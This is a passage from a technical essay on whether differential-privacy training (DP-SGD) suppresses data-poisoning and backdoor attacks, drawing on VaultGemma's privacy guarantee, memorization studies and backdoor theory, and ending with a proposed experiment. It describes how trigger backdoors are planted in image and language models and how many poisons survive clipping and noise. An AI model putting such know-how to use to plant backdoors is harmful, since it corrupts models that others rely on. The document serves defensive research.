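If private training suppresses what a model learns from only a few examples, it should lower accuracy more for subpopulations with less representation in the data. Feldman reports that Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found this in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). He also describes work by Carlini and colleagues that ranked pictures by the strongest privacy setting at which a model still classified them correctly. The pictures that private models got wrong were outliers or unusual members of their class, such as oddly drawn 3s.

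DP-SGD can't treat an honest group of examples differently from a poisoned one. In the earlier example of 50,000 pictures, 14 poisons whose gradients all point the same way can outweigh the accumulated noise by a factor of about 10. The same limit applies to 14 honest photographs of a rare dog breed, but their combined effect is probably smaller because they weren't chosen to have gradients that agree, as an attacker's pictures can be. This may be why Oprea and Jagielski found that private models most often misclassified the points that were easiest to poison.

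Ordinary training has the opposite problem with the same groups, because it can memorize their records. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of medical-imaging models by Knolle and colleagues from the same year. For some patients, an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether a model had trained on their records, and these patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. Averaged over all patients, the attack barely beat chance, which hid the memorized records. Clean accuracy is also an average, so it can hide the loss of honest exceptions under private training.

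### VaultGemma

Most of the private models so far are small. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters and, at the time, the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a guarantee of epsilon at most 2 and delta about one in ten billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

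The guarantee protects individual stretches of text, and a long or repeated document spans several of them. Some documents entered the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies at an epsilon of 2, the permitted factor is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to rule anything out.

In a post announcing the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that under this guarantee, if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", and its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on the sequence. If many sequences contain relevant information, the model can generally provide it. This applies the prediction about exceptions and rules to facts.

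The first half follows from the guarantee if "essentially" is read loosely. An epsilon of 2 allows an answer's probability to rise by a factor of 7.4, so an answer that 1 percent of models would guess without the sequence could come from up to 7.4 percent of models trained on it. The second half is an observation about how models learn, and the guarantee neither implies it nor rules it out.

Sinha and McKenna don't say how many sequences count as "many", but the technical report gives enough detail for a rough estimate. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. By the earlier formula, $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, one sequence can push the model by at most about 2 percent of the accumulated noise. About 50 sequences would have to push in exactly the same direction to match the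 noise, and the pushes from real sequences about the same fact would be much less aligned. A fact that appears on a few dozen web pages could easily be lost, though most people would not call it a secret.

Google's memorization test looked for copied text. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues prompted the privately trained model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its output with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no approximate ones, which they defined as differing by up to 10 percent. On the same test, every Gemma model trained without privacy showed some memorization, including models with a newer training recipe.

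The difference is smaller than it sounds, because *Gemma 2* (2024) had already reported memorization below 0.1 percent for that generation of models, which were trained without differential privacy. Xiong and colleagues report that language models seldom reproduce text that appears only rarely in their training data, so much of what ordinary Gemma models recite is probably repeated text. If so, VaultGemma's memorization rate of zero is evidence that private training suppressed repeated strings, which its guarantee does little to protect. The test can't detect that a model has stored a single fact or label if the model can't recite the surrounding 50 tokens, so it largely fails to measure exceptions in Feldman's sense.

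### Facts that private models fail to learn

VaultGemma's benchmark scores fit the idea that private training keeps a model from learning many facts. On TriviaQA, which consists of quiz questions, it scored 11.24 percent, compared with 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, VaultGemma scored 46.16 percent and Gemma 3 1B scored 49.28. SIQA questions have three choices, so guessing would score about 33 percent, and the two gaps are not directly comparable.

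Ramesh and colleagues asked VaultGemma and several other models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A separate model split each article into individual claims and checked them against the matching Wikipedia article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that passed this check.

| Wikipedia articles | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | VaultGemma | GPT-2 XL (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
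| AI topics | 49.4 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science topics | 50.3 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Random sample | 28.7 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters, which may explain part of the gap. Gemma 3, which is the same size as VaultGemma, also outperformed it on all three sets. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which could not have been trained on them because they were all published later. But nobody counted how often each fact appeared in the training data, so these results can't show that the missing facts were the rare ones.

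In another experiment, which comes closer to that question, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that had seen no text from after 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI products that did not exist before 2020 and on related topics. The researchers chose the 124 articles so that several mentioned the same thing, which would let a private model learn about it without memorizing any single article. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims on these topics from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8 percent with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6 percent with an epsilon of 8. The second figure is slightly below the share before fine-tuning. The differences are small, and at an epsilon of 16 the gap from ordinary fine-tuning wasn't statistically significant. But five graduate students who rated a sample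 of the articles also found more unsupported claims in the private model's output.

In the same experiments, the private models often predicted the text of the science articles better on average than the non-private model, even though they produced fewer correct facts. A developer who looked only at average prediction error could conclude that private training had done no harm.

### When a rule behaves like an exception

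Private training suppresses random strings very effectively, but it also removes real knowledge that rests on several examples. A poison that disappears under private training may therefore have been an exception, or a rule with too few examples to be learned despite the noise.

The same data can also lead one model to learn a rule and another to memorize a set of exceptions. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed this with invented job applications. An unstated rule determined each applicant's portal number from six details in the application. The rule had five levels of difficulty, from a small lookup table to a complicated formula. At the easy level, the models learned the rule within a few passes through the data and memorized almost nothing. At the harder levels, they couldn't find the rule and instead stored each number as an exception tied to the applicant's name.

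Clipping and noise can plausibly turn a pattern that a network would learn as a rule into one that it could only memorize example by example. A network that learns a faint trigger as a rule under ordinary training might not find that rule under DP-SGD, which also prevents it from memorizing the separate examples. The backdoor would then fail because private training had changed how the network learns the trigger, which is what the experimenter wanted to measure.

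Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measure memorization without adding noise. They split the data at random into two halves, train one model on each, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same piece of text:

$$\text{advantage} = \log p_{\text{trained on it}} - \log p_{\text{trained on the other half}}.$$

Anything that both halves of the data support raises both networks' probabilities, so it cancels out of the advantage. If a backdoor used 500 triggered pictures, each half would contain about 250, so both networks should learn the trigger and the advantage should be close to zero. A single poison would be in only one half, and its advantage would be large. Identical copies would also cancel out, as they do with the memorization score. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also use the advantage as a penalty during training. They report that this brought memorization of personal details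 close to the level of an untrained model while losing little of what fine-tuning had gained, whereas differential privacy lost most of it.

Randomly mislabelled examples in the same run, as described earlier, help to interpret a backdoor that survives private training. Interpreting one that fails would also require an honest pattern of the same size in that run. In the question dataset where Xu and colleagues planted 25 triggered texts, that pattern could be 25 unaltered questions that share a phrase and have a correct label a model couldn't predict from the rest of the data. If the private model also fails to learn those, the backdoor's failure shows only that 25 examples were too few at that level of clipping and noise.

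## What does the gap between targeted poisons and trigger backdoors show?

The argument for using private training as a test starts from the fact that DP-SGD limits how much any one example can affect a network. A single targeted poison usually fails under this limit, while a backdoor planted with hundreds of triggered examples often survives. By this reasoning, the network must have learned the targeted poison as an exception and the backdoor as a rule.

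Both observations need qualifying. Targeted poisons fail reliably only when the attacker uses a single poison, and the backdoors that survived best were tested with very little noise. But the conclusion would not follow even if both observations held everywhere. A typical backdoor differs from a typical targeted poison in both the number of poisons and whether they all push the network in the same direction. Either difference could explain why one attack fails and the other works.

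### Number and direction

The results so far cover the four possible combinations unevenly.

| | Poisons push separately | Poisons push in a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Few** | One poison against one target: clipping cut success from 47 to 9 percent | About five poisons against one target: success stayed above 94 percent at every clipping norm |
| **Many** | Thousands of random label flips: clipping removed more than half of the accuracy loss | 500 triggered pictures: 99.9 percent success with clipping and weak noise, at most 1 percent at epsilon 2. Separately, 3,970 copies of one coat picture: clipping did not help |

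The triggered pictures come from Gao and colleagues (weak noise) and Razmi and colleagues (epsilon 2), and everything else comes from Hong and colleagues. The argument for private training as a test depends on comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right, which differ in both the number and the direction.

The five poisons aimed at one target and the copied coat picture both survive clipping, though neither gives a network varied examples to learn a rule from. Surviving this cap on each example's gradient therefore shows that the poisons' gradients add up, which happens when many varied examples share a rule and also when an attacker repeats one exception.

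The bottom left of the table is the weakest part because random label flips aim to lower overall accuracy, so they have no attack success rate to compare with the others. A proper comparison would put several hundred unrelated poisons, each with its own target, in one DP-SGD run, but nobody appears to have published one.

Targeted poisons and triggers also differ in how clean data affects them. Hong and colleagues distinguish feature collision, in which a poison contradicts what the model learns from clean examples, from feature insertion, in which it adds something absent from clean examples. A trigger is an insertion, so training on clean examples does not counteract it. A backdoor may survive for this reason alone, just as the attack using rare aeroplane pictures survived clipping in federated learning, where no honest participant held such pictures.

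The privacy guarantee cannot separate the two columns of the table. It gives the same limit for 500 copies of one picture, 500 pictures with one trigger and 500 unrelated pictures. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out exactly how much memorization it permits when a training set holds $k$ copies of one example. Suppose a share $x$ of networks would give the example its label without any copies. Under pure differential privacy, one copy can raise that share to at most

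$$\bar f(x) = \min\left(e^{\epsilon}x,\; 1 - e^{-\epsilon}(1-x)\right),$$

which combines the two inequalities that limited the memorization score of a single example. Each further copy applies $\bar f$ again, and the cap is the largest possible gap between the final share and $x$. (Epsilon here covers swapping one example for another.) For an epsilon of 1, the formula gives:

| Copies | Exact cap on the memorization score | Usual shortcut (one example at $k$ times the epsilon) |
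|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

Che and colleagues prove that a private algorithm can reach the exact cap by counting the copies and adding noise to the count, so no better analysis can lower the cap. Six copies are enough for the guarantee to allow almost complete memorization. If 500 unrelated poisons fail where 500 triggered ones succeed, the cause is how gradients accumulate during training, not the theorem.

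### The case for rules

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Every altered photograph was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, so it is hard to see why a defence should have removed it.

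Natural features can act as triggers without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues could make an ImageNet network predict "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a picture, without changing the training set. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers worked the same way on CIFAR-10. They conclude that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack, and they list the assumptions behind existing defences. One type of defence assumes that every useful natural feature appears in more examples than the attacker can poison. This is false for real datasets, where some useful features appear in very few examples.

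They also define how strong a feature is, in a way that bears directly on exceptions and rules. Let $g(k)$ be a network's average output on pictures that carry the trigger and were not in its training set, when exactly $k$ training pictures carried it. The strength of the trigger is what one more triggered picture adds:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

One experiment put a small red square on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, changed their labels to one class and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. When the networks were grouped by how many triggered pictures each had seen, the margin in favour of the attacker's class on unseen triggered pictures rose steadily with that number. The output on clean pictures did not change.

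A network that had only memorized its triggered pictures individually would not obviously respond to a new one, let alone respond more strongly as the number of others grew. These responses therefore favour the view that the network learned a rule. But a random half of the data contains about 250 of the 500 triggered pictures, and rarely fewer than 220 or more than 280. The measured curve covers only counts at which the pictures would give each other plenty of support on either account. It does not cover the handful of examples at which the network might have to learn each one as an exception.

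With 2,500 triggered pictures, the curve was flat. Networks trained on half of the data had seen about 1,250 of them, and one more made essentially no difference. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30 percent of the data, or about 750 triggered pictures, the trigger's strength reappeared. So one more poison has a small but real effect while the backdoor is forming, and essentially none once it has formed. Noise and clipping would presumably shift the rising part of the curve towards larger numbers of triggered pictures, which would fit Razmi and colleagues' finding that their backdoor returned above 500.

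Their detection method relies on the same mutual support. It searches for a group of training pictures that raise the network's output on one another more than other pictures do. In one test, ordinary training left the network with 19.9 percent accuracy on triggered test pictures. After they removed the highest-ranked tenth of the training set and retrained, accuracy rose to 85.1 percent, the same as on clean pictures. Unrelated exceptions would not form such a group, but copies of one picture would.

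The argument about natural features is weaker evidence than these measurements because it concerns what is in the data, and a natural feature can also be an exception. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding a single photograph quickly improves accuracy on the breed. Feldman would call that photograph a memorized example. Showing that triggers resemble natural features therefore doesn't show whether they resemble general patterns or memorized exceptions.

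The speed of learning also supports the rule account. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the loss on triggered and clean examples separately. The loss fell faster on the triggered examples in all nine, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell more slowly for two attacks that work through a network's internal features, one of which uses feature collisions, as the frog-and-aeroplane attack does. The loss also fell faster when there were more poisons.

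Li and colleagues explain the speed by saying that one shared pattern is easier to learn than thousands of varied pictures. However, repetition would also speed up learning, as it did with the copies of the coat picture, where there was no rule to learn.

Their attempt to undo the backdoor is better evidence. For the first 20 of 100 passes, their method keeps clean examples from reaching a very low loss. It then picks out the 1 percent of the training set with the lowest loss, about 500 pictures, on the assumption that most are poisons. For the remaining passes, it reverses the gradient on those 500, which pushes the network away from their labels, and trains normally on everything else, including the poisons it missed.

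With 10 percent of the data poisoned in the style of Gu and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 3 percent, and clean accuracy did not suffer. With half of the data poisoned, about 25,000 pictures, reversing the training on 500 of them still reduced success from 100 to 5 percent, though accuracy fell from 75.3 to 70.5 percent. If the network had stored 25,000 separate exceptions, the other 24,500 should have survived. The result makes much more sense if all the poisoned pictures had strengthened one association between the trigger and the label. Li and colleagues had less success against triggers that cover the whole picture. With half of the data poisoned, an attack using a blended image still succeeded 27 percent of the time.

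The reversed examples may have taught the network a new rule ("this pattern does not mean that label") instead of deleting an old one. Even so, a new rule could cancel the backdoor only if the network responded to all the triggered pictures in much the same way.

Some attacks in the same study still worked with only 50 or 100 poisons among 50,000 pictures. A network may need few examples to form a rule about a conspicuous trigger, so a developer can't assume that poisons are exceptions just because there are few of them.

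### The case for exceptions

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, by Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum, gives the most careful statement of the exception account and proves when a backdoor is possible. It considers problems with two classes, a fixed family of classifiers, and a trigger that changes an input without changing its true label. A set of inputs that never occur in ordinary data is "memorizable" if, whichever label an attacker assigns to the whole set, some classifier in the family gives every member that label and still classifies all ordinary data correctly. The memorization capacity is the largest number of separate sets that the family can memorize at once, whatever label the attacker assigns to each.

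Their main theorem shows that if the capacity for the sets of triggered inputs available to the attacker is at least one, then an effective trigger exists. With enough poisons, a learner that fits its training data perfectly will almost always mislabel nearly every input with that trigger. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor can meet the attacker's goals. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the definition and both parts of the theorem.

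A small example shows where the capacity comes from. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ between −3 and 3 and $x_2$, which is always 0 in ordinary data. The true class is positive when $x_1$ is above zero. An attacker's trigger sets $x_2$ to 1, and the attacker wants every triggered input to come out positive. The classifier

$$\text{sign}(x_1 + 4x_2)$$

does exactly that, and on ordinary data it is indistinguishable from the correct one. The whole backdoor sits in one weight that clean data never uses. Manoj and Blum show that linear classifiers over $d$ numbers have a capacity of at least $d - s$ when the data really varies in only $s$ dimensions. If $d$ is large enough, a random direction will probably serve as a trigger, so the attacker need not know the data. Their opposite case is a linear classifier whose ordinary data fills a solid region around the origin. No direction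 is unused, and the capacity is zero.

This is the spare-capacity story, and it explains why a backdoor can leave clean accuracy unchanged. It also yields a prediction about numbers. If $V$ is the VC dimension (a standard measure of how complicated a family of classifiers is), $a$ the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker can accept failure, and $p$ the accepted probability that the whole attack fails, the number of poisons required is at most of the order of

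$$\frac{V + \log(1/p)}{a}.$$

The number of poisoned examples required in Manoj and Blum's theorem does not depend on the size of the clean dataset. They point out that the poisoned share can therefore be vanishingly small. Souly and colleagues found much the same thing in language models four years later, although the theorem does not cover such models and would not give useful numbers for them.

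However, the theorem is weaker evidence that networks store poisons as exceptions than the word "memorization" suggests. The classifier memorizes a label for a whole region, including triggered inputs that were never in the training set. The attacker needs many poisons to make the learner extend the label to the rest of the region. In the two-number example, the learner ends up with a single weight that applies to every triggered input, which is clearly a rule. Manoj and Blum distinguish their notion of memorization from the memorization of training data that Feldman and Zhang measured.

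The theorem also assumes a learner that fits all of its training data, including the poisons. DP-SGD is designed to prevent that, so the theorem cannot be used to predict what private training will do. Another of their results is a little more relevant. It shows that a learner that keeps its weights small cannot fit the whole training set with a comfortable margin if there are enough small-trigger poisons. In the example, a trigger that set $x_2$ to 0.01 instead of 1 would need a weight above 300. Limits on how far the weights can move should therefore stop faint triggers before conspicuous ones, whichever account is right.

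### An exception for the group, a rule within it

The two cases conflict less than their advocates' terms imply. As a group, the 500 stop signs with a yellow square are an exception to everything else the network has learned. The network still learns a rule from them, because no single picture is needed and the behaviour extends to new stop signs. In Khaddaj and colleagues' notation, $g(500) - g(0)$ is large while $g(500) - g(499)$ is close to zero.

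If this is right, the useful question about private training is how many examples must share a pattern, whether planted or natural, before the model learns it despite clipping and noise.

Recent evidence from a larger model fits this. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a trigger word or phrase in film-review sentences and adapted Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to classify them. DP-SGD at an epsilon of 1 suppressed the backdoor when there were few poisons, but with 3,367 poisoned sentences, about 5 percent of the training sentences, the attack succeeded more than 97 percent of the time. That is far more poisons than the 500 pictures that an epsilon of 1 stopped in the experiment of Razmi and colleagues. But the *Amulet* experiment changed only the number of poisons, and 3,367 copies of one sentence might have got past DP-SGD as well.

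The rule a model learns for pictures with the trigger may be narrow. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacks with a fixed trigger are vulnerable when the trigger in a test picture differs from the one used in training. Such backdoors generalize well to new pictures with the same trigger but badly to altered versions of it. The language model in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* behaved similarly, although the experimenters had thought that a broad rule would take less room to encode than one particular string. Measuring attack success with the original trigger on new pictures tests only generalization across pictures, not across triggers.

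A trigger can also make a model reproduce a stored exception. Che and colleagues describe a model that reproduces a text word for word after one prompt containing a reserved trigger. Memorization scores based on the model's loss don't detect this because they measure only how well the model predicts the text from its own beginning. In this case, the response to the trigger is a rule, but the text it produces is an exception. Their adversary controls the training run or supplies the fine-tuning service, so their threat model excludes someone who can only add documents to another developer's data. Still, a low score on a poisoned example does not prove that the model hasn't stored what the attacker planted.

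### A comparison that changes one thing at a time

No published experiment appears to fix the number of poisons and vary only how much they have in common. The design proposed below would do this, and its predictions are based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

Train the same image network on CIFAR-10 with the same clipping norm, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps every time. Add $k$ poisons in one of three forms:

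- **Copies:** one picture with a small patch and a false label, repeated $k$ times.
- **One trigger:** $k$ different pictures with the same patch and the same false label.
- **Many triggers:** $k$ different pictures, each with its own patch and a false label.

The earlier example used reasonable settings: a sampling rate of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 1 and 5,000 steps. At these settings, one example can contribute about 0.7 times the accumulated noise. With $k = 100$, the copies' gradients point in exactly the same direction, so their sum could reach 70 times the noise. If about a third of each triggered picture's gradient went into learning the patch, the one-trigger group would reach a little over 20 times the noise. With many triggers, the poisons would not reinforce each other, and each would contribute about 0.7 times the noise. These are upper estimates, but the gaps between them are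 wide.

The pictures in the many-triggers group should have labels chosen at random from the wrong classes. If all 100 were labeled "frog", the network could learn the broad rule that any strange patch means frog, instead of learning 100 exceptions. A second version with one label throughout, tested on patches absent from training, would show whether the network had learned the broad rule.

For each trained network, the experimenter measures how often the network gives the poisoned training pictures their false labels, and how often the same patches make it give the attacker's label to pictures outside its training set. A private network trained without poisons is the baseline for both measurements.

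| If the network... | Copies | One trigger | Many triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| stores poisons one at a time | Keeps the false label on the copied picture, not on unseen ones | Fails, about as badly as many triggers | Fails |
| learns the trigger as a rule | Same | Works on unseen pictures | Fails |
| learns a rule only from a large enough group | Same | Works on unseen pictures above some $k$, fails below it | Fails at every $k$ |

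The most important comparison is between one trigger and many triggers, because these groups have the same size and the same variety of pictures. If both fail at a $k$ where ordinary training learns both, the result supports the exception account, and the number of poisons cannot explain it. If only the one-trigger group succeeds, the shared pattern made the difference. The last two rows look alike at any single $k$ above the threshold, so the experiment needs several values, perhaps from 10 to 1,000, with the clipping and noise unchanged.

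The copies test whether repetition alone can produce what looks like a general rule. If a patch that appeared on only one picture, repeated 100 times, also works on unseen pictures, then repetition is enough, and success in the one-trigger group would be much weaker evidence about variety.

Each private network needs to be compared with an ordinary network of the same clean accuracy, to show whether a poison failed because of private training or because the network had learned little. Matching accuracy by stopping ordinary training early would be misleading, because the loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* show that networks often learn triggers within two passes over the data. An early-stopped network could therefore have poor accuracy and a complete backdoor. A smaller network trained to the end would be a useful second comparison, because its accuracy is limited by capacity instead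 of training time. If the poison's success differs between the two ordinary networks, an experimenter could not attribute the private network's result to lower accuracy alone.

One run per group would not be enough. Gao and colleagues found with two small patches that success can depend on the patch's pixels, so testing a single patch could reverse the ranking of the groups. With 20 patches per group, the success rate of an attack that works about half the time would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a group where the attack nearly always works from one where it nearly always fails.
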